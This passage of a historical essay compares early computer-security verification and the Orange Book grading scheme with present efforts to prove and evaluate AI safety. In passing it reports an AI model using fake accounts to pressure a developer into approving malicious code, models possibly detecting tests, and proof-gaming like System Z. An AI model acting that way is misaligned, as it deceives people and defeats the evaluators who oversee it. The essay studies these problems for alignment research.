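The theorem as printed in 1976 was also false, because the definition of a secure system mistakenly left out the starting state. Bell conceded that the error was "real but not devastating", and it was easy to repair.

### The attempts at proof

Even with a perfect definition, someone would still have had to prove that real software met it. MacKenzie and Pottinger follow several attempts:

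| Project | What its makers proved | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| PSOS, a whole operating system (1973–1980) | Parts of the design and a little of the code | It remained mostly unproved |
| UCLA's kernel for Unix (late 1970s) | 35 to 40% of the kernel | Nobody finished the proof |
| Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program | The code, more than 4,000 lines | Its makers completed it |
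| SCOMP, Honeywell's secure computer (rated in 1985) | The design | Honeywell sold fewer than 30 |
| Security kernel for Digital's VAX computers (begun in 1981) | Part of the design | Digital cancelled it after field tests |

PSOS, the "Provably Secure Operating System", was the design that the NSA had been funding since 1973 at SRI International, a research institute in California. Its formal specification, the mathematical description of what the system should do, filled 400 pages. By 1980 its designers had suggested that the P might stand for "potentially".

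Customers had trouble specifying what they were buying. In 1976 the Defense Department ordered a secure network, Autodin II, without adequately defining a kernel or what the contractors had to prove. A dispute over the meaning of "formal specification" went to court, and the department cancelled the network in 1982.

The best figures on the labour of verification come from Gypsy, a set of verification tools that Donald Good developed at the University of Texas. In 1987, two specialists used the Encrypted Packet Interface as a benchmark and estimated that a highly trained person could verify 2 to 6 lines of code a day. At 250 working days a year, SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel would have taken 7 to 20 person-years to verify, and the trusted programs outside it about as long again. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements, so its proof would have taken 33 to 100 person-years, counting each statement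 as a line.

Those are large numbers, but the Defense Department could have paid for the work. At Gypsy's rate, proving MITRE's 1,000-instruction kernel would have taken at most two person-years, so the original plan was realistic for a kernel of that size. But the kernels that manufacturers tried to sell were ten to fifty times as large.

However, more money could not quickly increase the number of people able to do this work, which the same specialists thought was fewer than 200. Proving the VAX kernel would have occupied all of them for two to six months, even if they had divided the job perfectly. It would probably have taken longer, because this estimate uses the rate for a 4,000-line program, and in a larger program more parts can affect each other.

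### Proving the design but not the code

The usual compromise was to prove that the design was secure and leave the code unproved. The Defense Department accepted this even for A1, the highest class in its Orange Book. Robert Boyer had worked on PSOS and had built an automatic theorem prover with J Strother Moore. In 1985 the two argued that a proof about a design gives nobody a reason to trust the running program. They particularly disliked projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote and checked the specification, a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof".

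Peter Neumann, who had worked with Boyer on PSOS, defended proving designs. He said that by the time anyone had proved a system from the hardware up, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead. A proof that the code followed its specification was also worthless if the specification was wrong. Neumann used proof mainly to find mistakes, and thought that looking for them in the design gave the quickest results.

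The System Development Corporation's experience supports Boyer and Moore's account of how the work went wrong. On Autodin II, programmers could not understand the formal specifications, so the company gave the specification work to mathematicians. The programmers finished first, changing the design as they went, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the finished code. A proof based on such a specification can show only that the code does what it does. On Blacker, a later network project, the company taught the programmers the notation and had the mathematicians read the code, which uncovered problems early. Blacker earned the top rating in 1991, seven years after work began.

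Neumann was right about the delay. Digital had a working prototype of its VAX kernel in 1984 but did not begin full outside testing until late 1989, when the computer it ran on was already old and slow. Steven Lipner, by then the manager responsible, decided that too few customers would buy the kernel. The engineers had kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. They were confident that the kernel deserved the top rating, but they never completed its formal specification.

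Researchers did eventually succeed in proving properties of working software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the formal verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. DARPA (formerly ARPA) later used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that these components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, but that the effort required for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. The small kernel that the Anderson panel wanted was therefore possible, but it took more than thirty years.

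### Standing and security

Formal methods raised the field's standing long before they produced much security. Walker wrote in 1980 that widespread trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other activity, and he made verification the main technology his Defense Department initiative supported. Nobody had finished proving a full security kernel by then. Sponsors funded verification because it might provide certainty, which testing could not.

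Formal methods also helped the field by connecting it to theory, which let security researchers work on problems that theorists respected. By 1972 many academic computer scientists were already working on proofs about programs, and security gave them a demanding application and a customer with money. Security agencies helped pay for Gypsy and rival tools, and around 1987 the Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare lectured on formal methods at the NSA.

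A shared definition also gave researchers something exact to disagree about. McLean could refute a claim about the Basic Security Theorem in four pages because Bell and LaPadula had stated it precisely. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in modern notation so that people could discuss it more scientifically. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at SRI, had already proposed an alternative called noninterference, in which one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. This definition covers covert channels, but critics found it even harder to build a useful system that obeyed it.

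The gains in security were much smaller. Proof exposed some bad designs, and a few organisations bought better-protected machines. But by the mid-1990s manufacturers were proving designs no more often than they had ten years earlier, and proof of code had not become routine. Most civilian customers did not think they faced a threat serious enough to need proof.

Prestige also distorted the research. McLean complained that security researchers expected every new security model to come with its own version of the Basic Security Theorem, although proving it again was a waste of time. They valued a theorem because it looked like progress. Alignment researchers could easily repeat this mistake, because a hiring committee can judge a theorem about an idealised agent more easily than evidence about whether a particular AI system can be trusted.

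### Proved guarantees for AI

Several alignment researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Proponents call the approach guaranteed safe AI, after a framework that David Dalrymple and several co-authors published in May 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a £59 million programme to pursue the idea. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

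The plan centred on a gatekeeper, which resembles a reference monitor for an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI helps to run an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, including what they are unsure of. They also write a specification, such as a limit on how much the AI's action may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI proposes an action together with a proof that, in the model, the action stays within the limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it reached its answer. If the check fails, the program blocks the action and a simpler backup controller takes over.

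The proof may be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns the system a number, similar to its stored energy, that falls whenever the system is away from its resting point. If such a function exists, the system will settle at that point. An AI can search for the function by trial and error, while the checker only has to confirm that the number always falls.

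A gatekeeper can approve only the actions it can verify as safe and reject everything else, including some harmless actions. Some sceptics object that computer science rules this out, because no program can decide for every other program whether it is safe, but a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't verify doesn't need to judge every program correctly. Its engineers then have the practical problem of keeping the rejections from making the AI useless.

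Two other objections are more serious, and security engineers met both in the 1980s. The first is that a guarantee covers only what the model includes. Engineers who proved a kernel secure could still miss a leak through the system clock. A model of society, or of a person whom an AI might manipulate, would omit far more than a model of a computer. The second is that the specification can be wrong. "No blackout" is fairly easy to specify formally, but nobody has a formula for doing what a user intends. The gatekeeper therefore looks promising for narrow industrial tasks but much less so for a general assistant.

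By 2026 ARIA had largely moved away from the original plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

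The other reason was political. The plan had assumed that governments and companies might agree to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. The Air Force could refuse to put secrets on a computer without an approved kernel because it owned both the secrets and the computer, but no one has that authority over everyone who uses AI.

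ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on using AI to verify ordinary software, starting with cybersecurity. Its current call for proposals is for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, which a computer program can verify line by line. A separate team will attack each component. This work may well make computers safer from AI-assisted hackers. It does less for alignment, because verifying a firewall does not establish whether the AI that wrote it pursues what its users intend.

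### When AI writes the proofs

The shortage of labour that held back proofs of code in the 1980s is disappearing, and the best demonstration so far comes from mathematics. Finite simple groups are the indivisible building blocks of finite symmetries, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 authors. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that a computer can check in full. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in the proof language Lean in 24 days.

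The Feit–Thompson theorem, a small part of the same proof, took 15 people six years to formalise, or up to 90 person-years. In September, 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that an AI system built by a team at Tsinghua University and elsewhere had formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. Axiom's agents formalised the whole classification the following month. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes completing a formalisation that mathematicians had expected to take years.

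The figure of 90 person-years is close to the upper end of the Gypsy estimate for the VAX kernel. The comparison is imperfect, because a line of mathematical proof is not equivalent to a line of verified software, and programs have untidy details that pure mathematics avoids. Still, the wage bill and the supply of 200 specialists no longer have to determine whether anyone attempts such a proof. Speed also weakens Neumann's argument about moving targets, because if agents can verify a system in days, its maker can verify every new version.

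Nobody has to trust the agents either, because Lean has its own kernel, a small program that checks each logical step. Its role is much like that of the kernel in a secure operating system. The checking is strict enough to expose old errors. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and say they avoided it by taking a different approach.

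However, Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. This risk is small for the classification, because the statement is short and experts can read it and agree on it. But they took decades to reach that statement. Mathematicians were still discovering simple groups while they worked on the proof, so for much of that time nobody could have written down the complete list. The Tsinghua system's developers counted faithfulness to the original texts among their main difficulties, and had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic sources.

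Alignment researchers have no agreed statement to prove. "The system does what its users intend" doesn't specify which users, what happens when they disagree, or what they would want if they understood the consequences. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme funds tools to help people state and examine their requirements, and social scientists to study whose preferences a specification should reflect. This work is sensible to fund, but it will not speed up as proof-writing has, because the answers depend on people and institutions as well as on computation.

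Fast proofs could even make a bad specification more dangerous. Dalrymple argues that an AI would find a proof checker harder to exploit than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. But a proof covers only the property someone wrote down, which may not capture what they wanted. System Z satisfied its definition of security in every case and still defeated the definition's purpose, much as the CoastRunners boat defeated the purpose of its score. Training an AI to produce programs with valid proofs would reward solutions like System Z, and the AI could search for them far faster than McLean did.

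Before relying on a proposed definition of safe behaviour, alignment researchers could ask AI agents, and pay people, to construct systems that satisfy it but are plainly unsafe. McLean needed only one short paragraph to describe System Z, a counterexample of this kind in computer security, but he published it more than a decade after the model it undermined, when manufacturers had already built products around that model.

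## The Orange Book, a government standard for judging products

Research contractors built most of the Defense Department's secure operating systems in the 1970s, and few ordinary customers could buy one. After Stephen Walker moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, he changed the arrangement so that manufacturers would add protection to the computers they already sold to everyone. The government would then examine each product and publish its grade.

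Lipner could not establish where the idea of grading commercial products came from. Walker did not mention the change in his oral history. Sheila Brand, later the Orange Book's main author, traced it to a 1977 workshop on auditing computer security, but the workshop's report does not explicitly call for such grading. The idea's appeal is clearer. Anderson's panel had assumed that the government would finish the research and then order secure computers from whoever could build them, and in its report it almost ignored computer makers' need to please other customers. Manufacturers also objected less to grading than to building a kernel to the government's specification.

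### The evaluation centre

The NSA was the obvious agency to grade products, but it was used to buying code machines. When it bought them, it told a contractor exactly what to build, required security clearances for the contractor's staff, and kept the design secret. Walker wanted an agency that would persuade companies to improve products they sold openly. He first proposed a self-governing office inside the NSA, without success. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan for a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

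That August Walker explained the plan to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. As he remembered it thirteen years later, Inman listened quietly until he heard "Department of Commerce", then pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Inman then calmed down, asked about the earlier plan, and offered to support a centre inside the NSA that would work differently from the rest of the agency. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed to this in private with Walker's boss, Gerald Dineen.

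The centre opened in 1981 with Roger Schell as deputy director. It did not stay independent, and by 1990 the NSA had merged its research and evaluation work into the agency's older work of protecting communications. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that the efforts of the NSA and the standards bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fell short of what was needed, and that each agency's main mission limited how far it would go. The NSA's main mission included reading other countries' communications, which is harder when good protection is widely sold.

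### Seven classes

The centre's first public draft appeared in May 1982 in a powder-blue cover. Schaefer, who worked there, remembers a white draft and one in "a sickly shade of olive green" before the orange version of August 1983. The department reissued the book as an official standard in December 1985.

Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. The examples in this table come from the blue draft and from a speech Schell gave the same month:

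| Class | What it required | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | Any product nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files | Unix and most other mature commercial systems |
| C2 | A log of what each person did, and no leftover data in new files | RACF, an IBM add-on for its mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules against reading up and writing down | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
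| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a search for covert channels | The Pentagon data centre's Multics |
| B3 | A reference monitor simple enough to analyse, and a convincing argument that its design fits the model | The Multics kernel that Project Guardian never finished |
| A1 | A proof, made with approved software, that the design fits the model | Honeywell's SCOMP |

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE drew up an earlier scheme in 1979 that required labels at every level a product could earn except the lowest. The Orange Book's two C classes, which did not require labels, were a concession to the products then on sale. The centre expected manufacturers to enter at C2, add labels to reach B1, which its staff called "mandatory access control training wheels", and then move on to B2 and above, where the staff thought the interesting work was.

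In the blue draft, B1 did not include the rule against writing data to a lower security level. The final version restored the rule so that programmers would not have to write different versions of an application for B1 and B2. This made sense only if labels were about to become common, which everyone involved assumed.

The Orange Book also corrected the Anderson panel, which had wanted the checking mechanism to be small. It called for a simple organisation instead. Schaefer considers it a misconception that a small program must be simple. Some companies that misunderstood modular programming had limited the length of each module. Programmers broke off at the limit and carried on in another module, which made the whole program harder to follow.

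### How the grading went

IBM submitted RACF, which controlled access to files on its mainframes. The blue draft had named it as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1. The official documents don't explain why. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's failure to guarantee that a new file contained nothing from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought providing this guarantee would slow the machine too much, though a competitor, ACF2, provided it and earned C2 at about the same time.

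IBM could have foreseen that problem by reading the book, but later disputes were harder to predict. The book's writers had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, while the evaluators had only the text. The final version left out the draft's examples. C2, for instance, required controls on "named objects", such as files and programs, but nobody had said whether a channel for passing messages between programs was a named object. The centre ran an online forum where evaluators and manufacturers argued about such questions, and it accumulated more than 2,500 entries. In March 1988 one entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

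The book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators also insisted on much more, because without it they could not understand the products well enough to judge them. Manufacturers hired people to write documents for the evaluators, which their own programmers did not use.

Sorting Lipner's count of completed evaluations into two periods shows how few products climbed:

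| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

By 1990 three products were rated B2 or above. Two were general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, and the third was a secure local network. The later figures for the upper classes make the market look healthier than it was, because several of the products counted were new versions of SCOMP or of a secure version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers. IBM had built the secure Xenix and then given it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Digital's VAX kernel never appeared in the table.

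### C2 by '92

The upper rating classes failed mainly for lack of buyers. Military customers would ask for strong security when inviting bids and then waive the requirement. When Honeywell planned a successor to SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more of the market than a B3 rating, so the company gave up formal proof. The government also restricted exports of B3 and A1 systems, even to close NATO allies, which shrank the market for the products it most wanted companies to make.

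Commercial customers didn't use classification labels, and Schaefer recalls that banks worried far more about someone altering a transaction than about someone reading it. Labels were awkward even for the military. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in an email system for messages at several levels of secrecy and found the system almost unusable.

The centre lowered its aim to C2. A federal policy of 1987 required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy worked, because most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through C2 and it became hard for an agency to buy one without the rating. But the success seems to have come late, by his own numbers. Only two C2 evaluations finished in 1991 and 1992 combined, while 28 of the 76 evaluations of all classes finished in 1994 and 1995. The policy may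 still have caused that later rush, since an evaluation could take years.

A product's C2 rating did not necessarily apply to the computers people used. In 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held the rating only when running on a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

### The Common Criteria

European governments complained that each Orange Book class combined a set of features with a degree of assurance, so a product that did something simple very reliably had no suitable class. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), an evaluation specialist's retrospective, calls these packages well thought out but suited to too narrow a range of products. Britain and other countries wrote criteria that graded features and assurance separately. The American process was open only to American companies, and a company selling in both America and Europe needed two evaluations.

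In 1999 the governments adopted a joint scheme, the Common Criteria, under which members accept each other's results. Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations and nine more that recognised them. But the new scheme still involved heavy documentation and frequent interpretations. From the late 1990s, independent researchers were regularly finding and publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. The members eventually concluded that examining a design through its documents brought no benefit. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme announced that evaluating a whole operating system did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test only specific features against specific requirements.

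### Was it worth doing?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good. It drew researchers and manufacturers into labels, formal models and paperwork that few customers wanted. He is well placed to judge but has a stake in the answer. He sat on the Anderson panel, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, cancelled Digital's bid for an A1 rating, and later ran Microsoft's programme for writing safer software, which took a different approach from the Orange Book.

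He concedes that the book got manufacturers' attention. Most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating for their operating systems, and the features it required, such as individual logins and audit logs, are now ordinary. He leaves open whether these features would have appeared anyway. Nobody can settle that, but time-sharing customers had their own reasons to want logins.

The effect on the field's standing is easier to defend. Most manufacturers that took part employed at least one person, and often a small staff, to work on product security and evaluation. These people could cite a government deadline to their managers. Specialists who had previously given advice now had an official role, and a company could lose a rating if those specialists disagreed with its engineers. A standard that binds outsiders is one sign of an established discipline, and the field obtained one while the products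 it graded were still easy to break into. Alignment could gain standing in the same way, and the people who relied on the grades would again be the ones harmed.

### Who evaluates AI models

For AI, the American government chose the host that Walker had wanted, NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), Microsoft announced agreements for that centre and Britain's AI Security Institute to help test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. This collaborative work does not give customers a grade for comparing different companies' models.

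Much the same institutions that produced the Orange Book may help set standards for evaluating AI. US Executive Order 14409 provides for classified AI benchmarking and lets officials name organisations as "trusted partners". According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, that designation lacks established criteria. The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE to assess evaluation standards, and have NIST consult the NSA on who qualifies as a partner.

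The European Union has relied more on law. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them. By signing the code, developers of the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control over a model, and to report to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for neglecting its duties but not for its model's low alignment rating, because no scale for rating alignment exists.

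Companies also assess themselves. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on that document, points out that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low". It adds that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, meaning that models now did too well for the scores to be informative.

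The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

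A grade based on limited capability would no longer hold once a more capable model was released. METR's review was also lightweight by the standards of the 1980s. An Orange Book evaluator examined the product and had the final say, whereas METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it did not remove anything.

Companies have since begun to give some outside evaluators much closer access, but this does not mean the public can check what the evaluators find. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section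 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

An evaluator's disagreement also has fewer consequences for an AI developer than it had for IBM. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR has no rating to refuse, whereas the centre could refuse one when a case was inadequate, as it did with RACF.

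### Can anyone grade alignment?

The Orange Book at least covered properties that an evaluator could test, such as whether a user with a Secret clearance could open a Top Secret file. Alignment concerns what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried, including some where it could do more damage than it can now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

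A mainframe also could not detect that it was being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the British institute in which an Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had detected that they were being tested. The behaviour on the test would look the same in both cases, but a grade would mean something different in each.

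Schell's concern that a tiger team's failure might reflect only the team's lack of skill also applies to AI auditors. Schaefer recalls that some manufacturers in the 1970s advertised such failures anyway, although a new team could usually break in within a couple of weeks. Evaluators can measure AI auditors' skill by training models to have hidden bad habits and seeing whether an auditing team discovers them. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find any in a commercial model is weak evidence that the model has none.

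The safeguards around a model are easier to grade than the model's values. An evaluator can check whether a company records everything its AI agents do, what share of planted misbehaviour its monitors catch, and whether an agent in a test can reach the open internet. These checks resemble the C2 requirements for audit logs and clean files. They are useful as long as the models can't evade the safeguards, but a buyer would need to understand that a good grade for monitoring doesn't show that the model is aligned.

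Such a grade should probably apply to the whole company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment than the usual examination of one model at its public release. An Orange Book rating applied to one version of a product, which was often out of date by the time the evaluators finished. AI companies replace their models even faster, and they use new ones internally before releasing them, so a test at release would come too late for some of the danger.

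### Who would need the grade

Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, studied security standards for a Microsoft project on what AI evaluation can learn from other industries. His study, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls setting standards and testing systems against them "at best a partial success". He attributes much of the trouble to politics and policy, and expects AI standards to succeed and fail in similar ways. Microsoft's summary of eight such studies, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, repeats his point that early design choices reflect the time when they were made and are hard to undo later.

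The Orange Book supports Baker's point, although Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in rules that are easy to change. The Orange Book was written for a mainframe shared by people with different clearances, and it came into force as offices were moving to personal computers and networks. An AI standard written today could make the same mistake by assuming a single model that answers one person at a time, when companies already run large groups of agents together. Legislators could limit the damage by giving each requirement an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it.

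A standard also needs someone to enforce it. Government purchasing is the simplest method, and Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, looks to cybersecurity procurement for ways to make AI standards binding. C2's record suggests that a purchasing rule can work when manufacturers are already close to meeting it. Purchasing rules did much less for the higher classes, because the government was too small a customer to change how companies designed their products and often didn't insist on those classes. AI companies also have many private customers, so a government that wanted much more than they already offered would have to pay for the difference.

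A law that gave AI companies a legal defence if they had earned the grade would give all of them a reason to want it, whether or not they sold to the government. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) discusses a similar law in Ohio, which gives businesses a defence after a data breach if they had adopted suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. However, Choi criticises NIST's current frameworks for avoiding concrete measurements. If an AI standard were equally vague, a company could claim to follow it without being any safer, and use that claim to defeat a lawsuit by the victims of an accident.

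Congress may decide the matter before anyone has a good measurement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares a federal proposal called the Frontier Act with a leaked alternative drafted by Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's version was stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would override so much state law. Until the measurements improve, legal protection is safest when it depends on facts outsiders can verify, such as whether a company monitored its agents and reported what it found. A company that wants protection because its model is aligned should have to show how its evaluators would have detected misalignment.

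## The first conferences and the dispute over open publication

Stephen Walker's plan for grading commercial computers depended on manufacturers taking part, and in 1979 the Defense Department began holding seminars to explain what it wanted. These grew into the National Computer Security Conference, which the NSA's evaluation centre ran with the National Bureau of Standards. Manufacturers had reason to attend because they could question the people who would grade their products. Young academics probably gained less from speaking there, because explaining a federal standard seldom helped anyone win promotion at a university.

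The conferences that came to matter in universities belonged mostly to professional societies:

| Conference | Organiser | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | IEEE Computer Society | Academics and government-funded researchers |
| Crypto | International Association for Cryptologic Research | Cryptographers, many of them mathematicians |
| USENIX Security Symposium | USENIX, which began as a Unix users' group | System administrators, later mainly academics |
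| Conference on Computer and Communications Security | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Academics and company researchers |
| Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | Internet Society | Network engineers and researchers |

Several of the arguments about formal models took place at the IEEE symposium. Goguen and Meseguer presented noninterference there, McLean presented System Z, and Bell rejected McLean's criticism there a year later. A government programme could not easily have given its critics a regular place to attack the model it had adopted, though it could have paid for all three papers.

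Computer science departments already gave selective conferences about as much weight as journals, so security researchers didn't have to persuade anyone to accept a new kind of publication. Their conferences still had to become selective enough for acceptance to mean something. This happened gradually, and there is no obvious date when hiring committees began to count the papers. Researchers now call the IEEE, USENIX, ACM and NDSS meetings the "big four".

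### Cryptography and the NSA

Publication caused more trouble in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, because published results could hinder the NSA's codebreaking and could not be taken back. A foreign government could protect its messages with a strong cipher described in a paper, or learn from a published attack that its own cipher was weak and abandon it.

The Data Encryption Standard shows what the agency was afraid of losing. IBM designed this cipher, and the American government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. While working on it, the designers discovered a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key.

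The designers chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, they did not publish their reasons, because doing so would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. Academics spent years wondering whether the tables contained a backdoor for the agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the design choice in 1994.

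People who used the cipher benefited, since they got the protection without the explanation. Researchers were harmed because they studied ciphers for about fifteen years without one of the basic tools of their subject and had no way to tell a precaution from a trap.

Academics also needed openness for their careers, because a university can't hire or promote someone for results it isn't allowed to see. Secrecy also makes the results less trustworthy. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, but nobody can fully prove this for the ciphers in everyday use. People trust such a cipher mainly because many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed. Schell's objection to tiger teams, that they may fail only for lack of skill, applies here too, but it is much weaker when thousands of people can read the design and any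 of them could make a reputation by breaking it.

Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key, was open researchers' greatest success. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, worked out the idea and a practical method by 1973, but the agency kept the work secret until 1997, so nobody outside could build on it or hire the mathematicians for it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method the following year. All five later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

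The NSA also paid for some academic research, but the recipients of some grants could not name the agency as the source. This was awkward for a field seeking recognition, because a grant from an anonymous sponsor adds very little to a researcher's standing among colleagues. Readers also like to know who chose the research problem.

Open publication let theorists treat cryptography as part of their own subject. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented a mathematical definition of secure encryption at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's call for papers still lists cryptography as a topic. Computer security as a whole took longer to gain acceptance, and its researchers could point to cryptography as the part mathematicians already respected.

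### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment researchers have always been able to publish, but for years they did so mostly in places that universities don't count as academic publications. Much of their work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where readers vote on and discuss posts, or as preprints, which are papers put online before review. Yudkowsky's dialogue on the security mindset and Pope's objections to his views both appeared without formal review.

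The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication, found fault with all the existing places to publish alignment research. Forums are very fast, but experts tend to examine closely only the most popular posts, and they get no academic credit for it. Workshops, the smaller meetings often attached to machine-learning conferences, accept good alignment papers along with many weak ones and don't give authors a formal publication. The main conferences do, but in the founders' view they favour short-term gains in performance over understanding, and their reviewers are rushed. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.

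The founders were arguing for their own project, so they had no reason to be generous to conferences. But people with no stake in an alignment journal make a similar complaint. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on training AI systems by reward, began taking submissions year-round in October. Its editors explained that a conference that assigns all its reviewers at once ends up choosing them by availability, and not necessarily by expertise.

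One large mainstream conference has included alignment for three editions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced a special track on alignment for its 2025 meeting. The track ran again in Singapore in January 2026, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists its papers under their own heading in its entry for the proceedings, *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). For the February 2027 meeting in Montréal, AAAI lists alignment as one of three technical tracks, alongside the main track and one on social impact.

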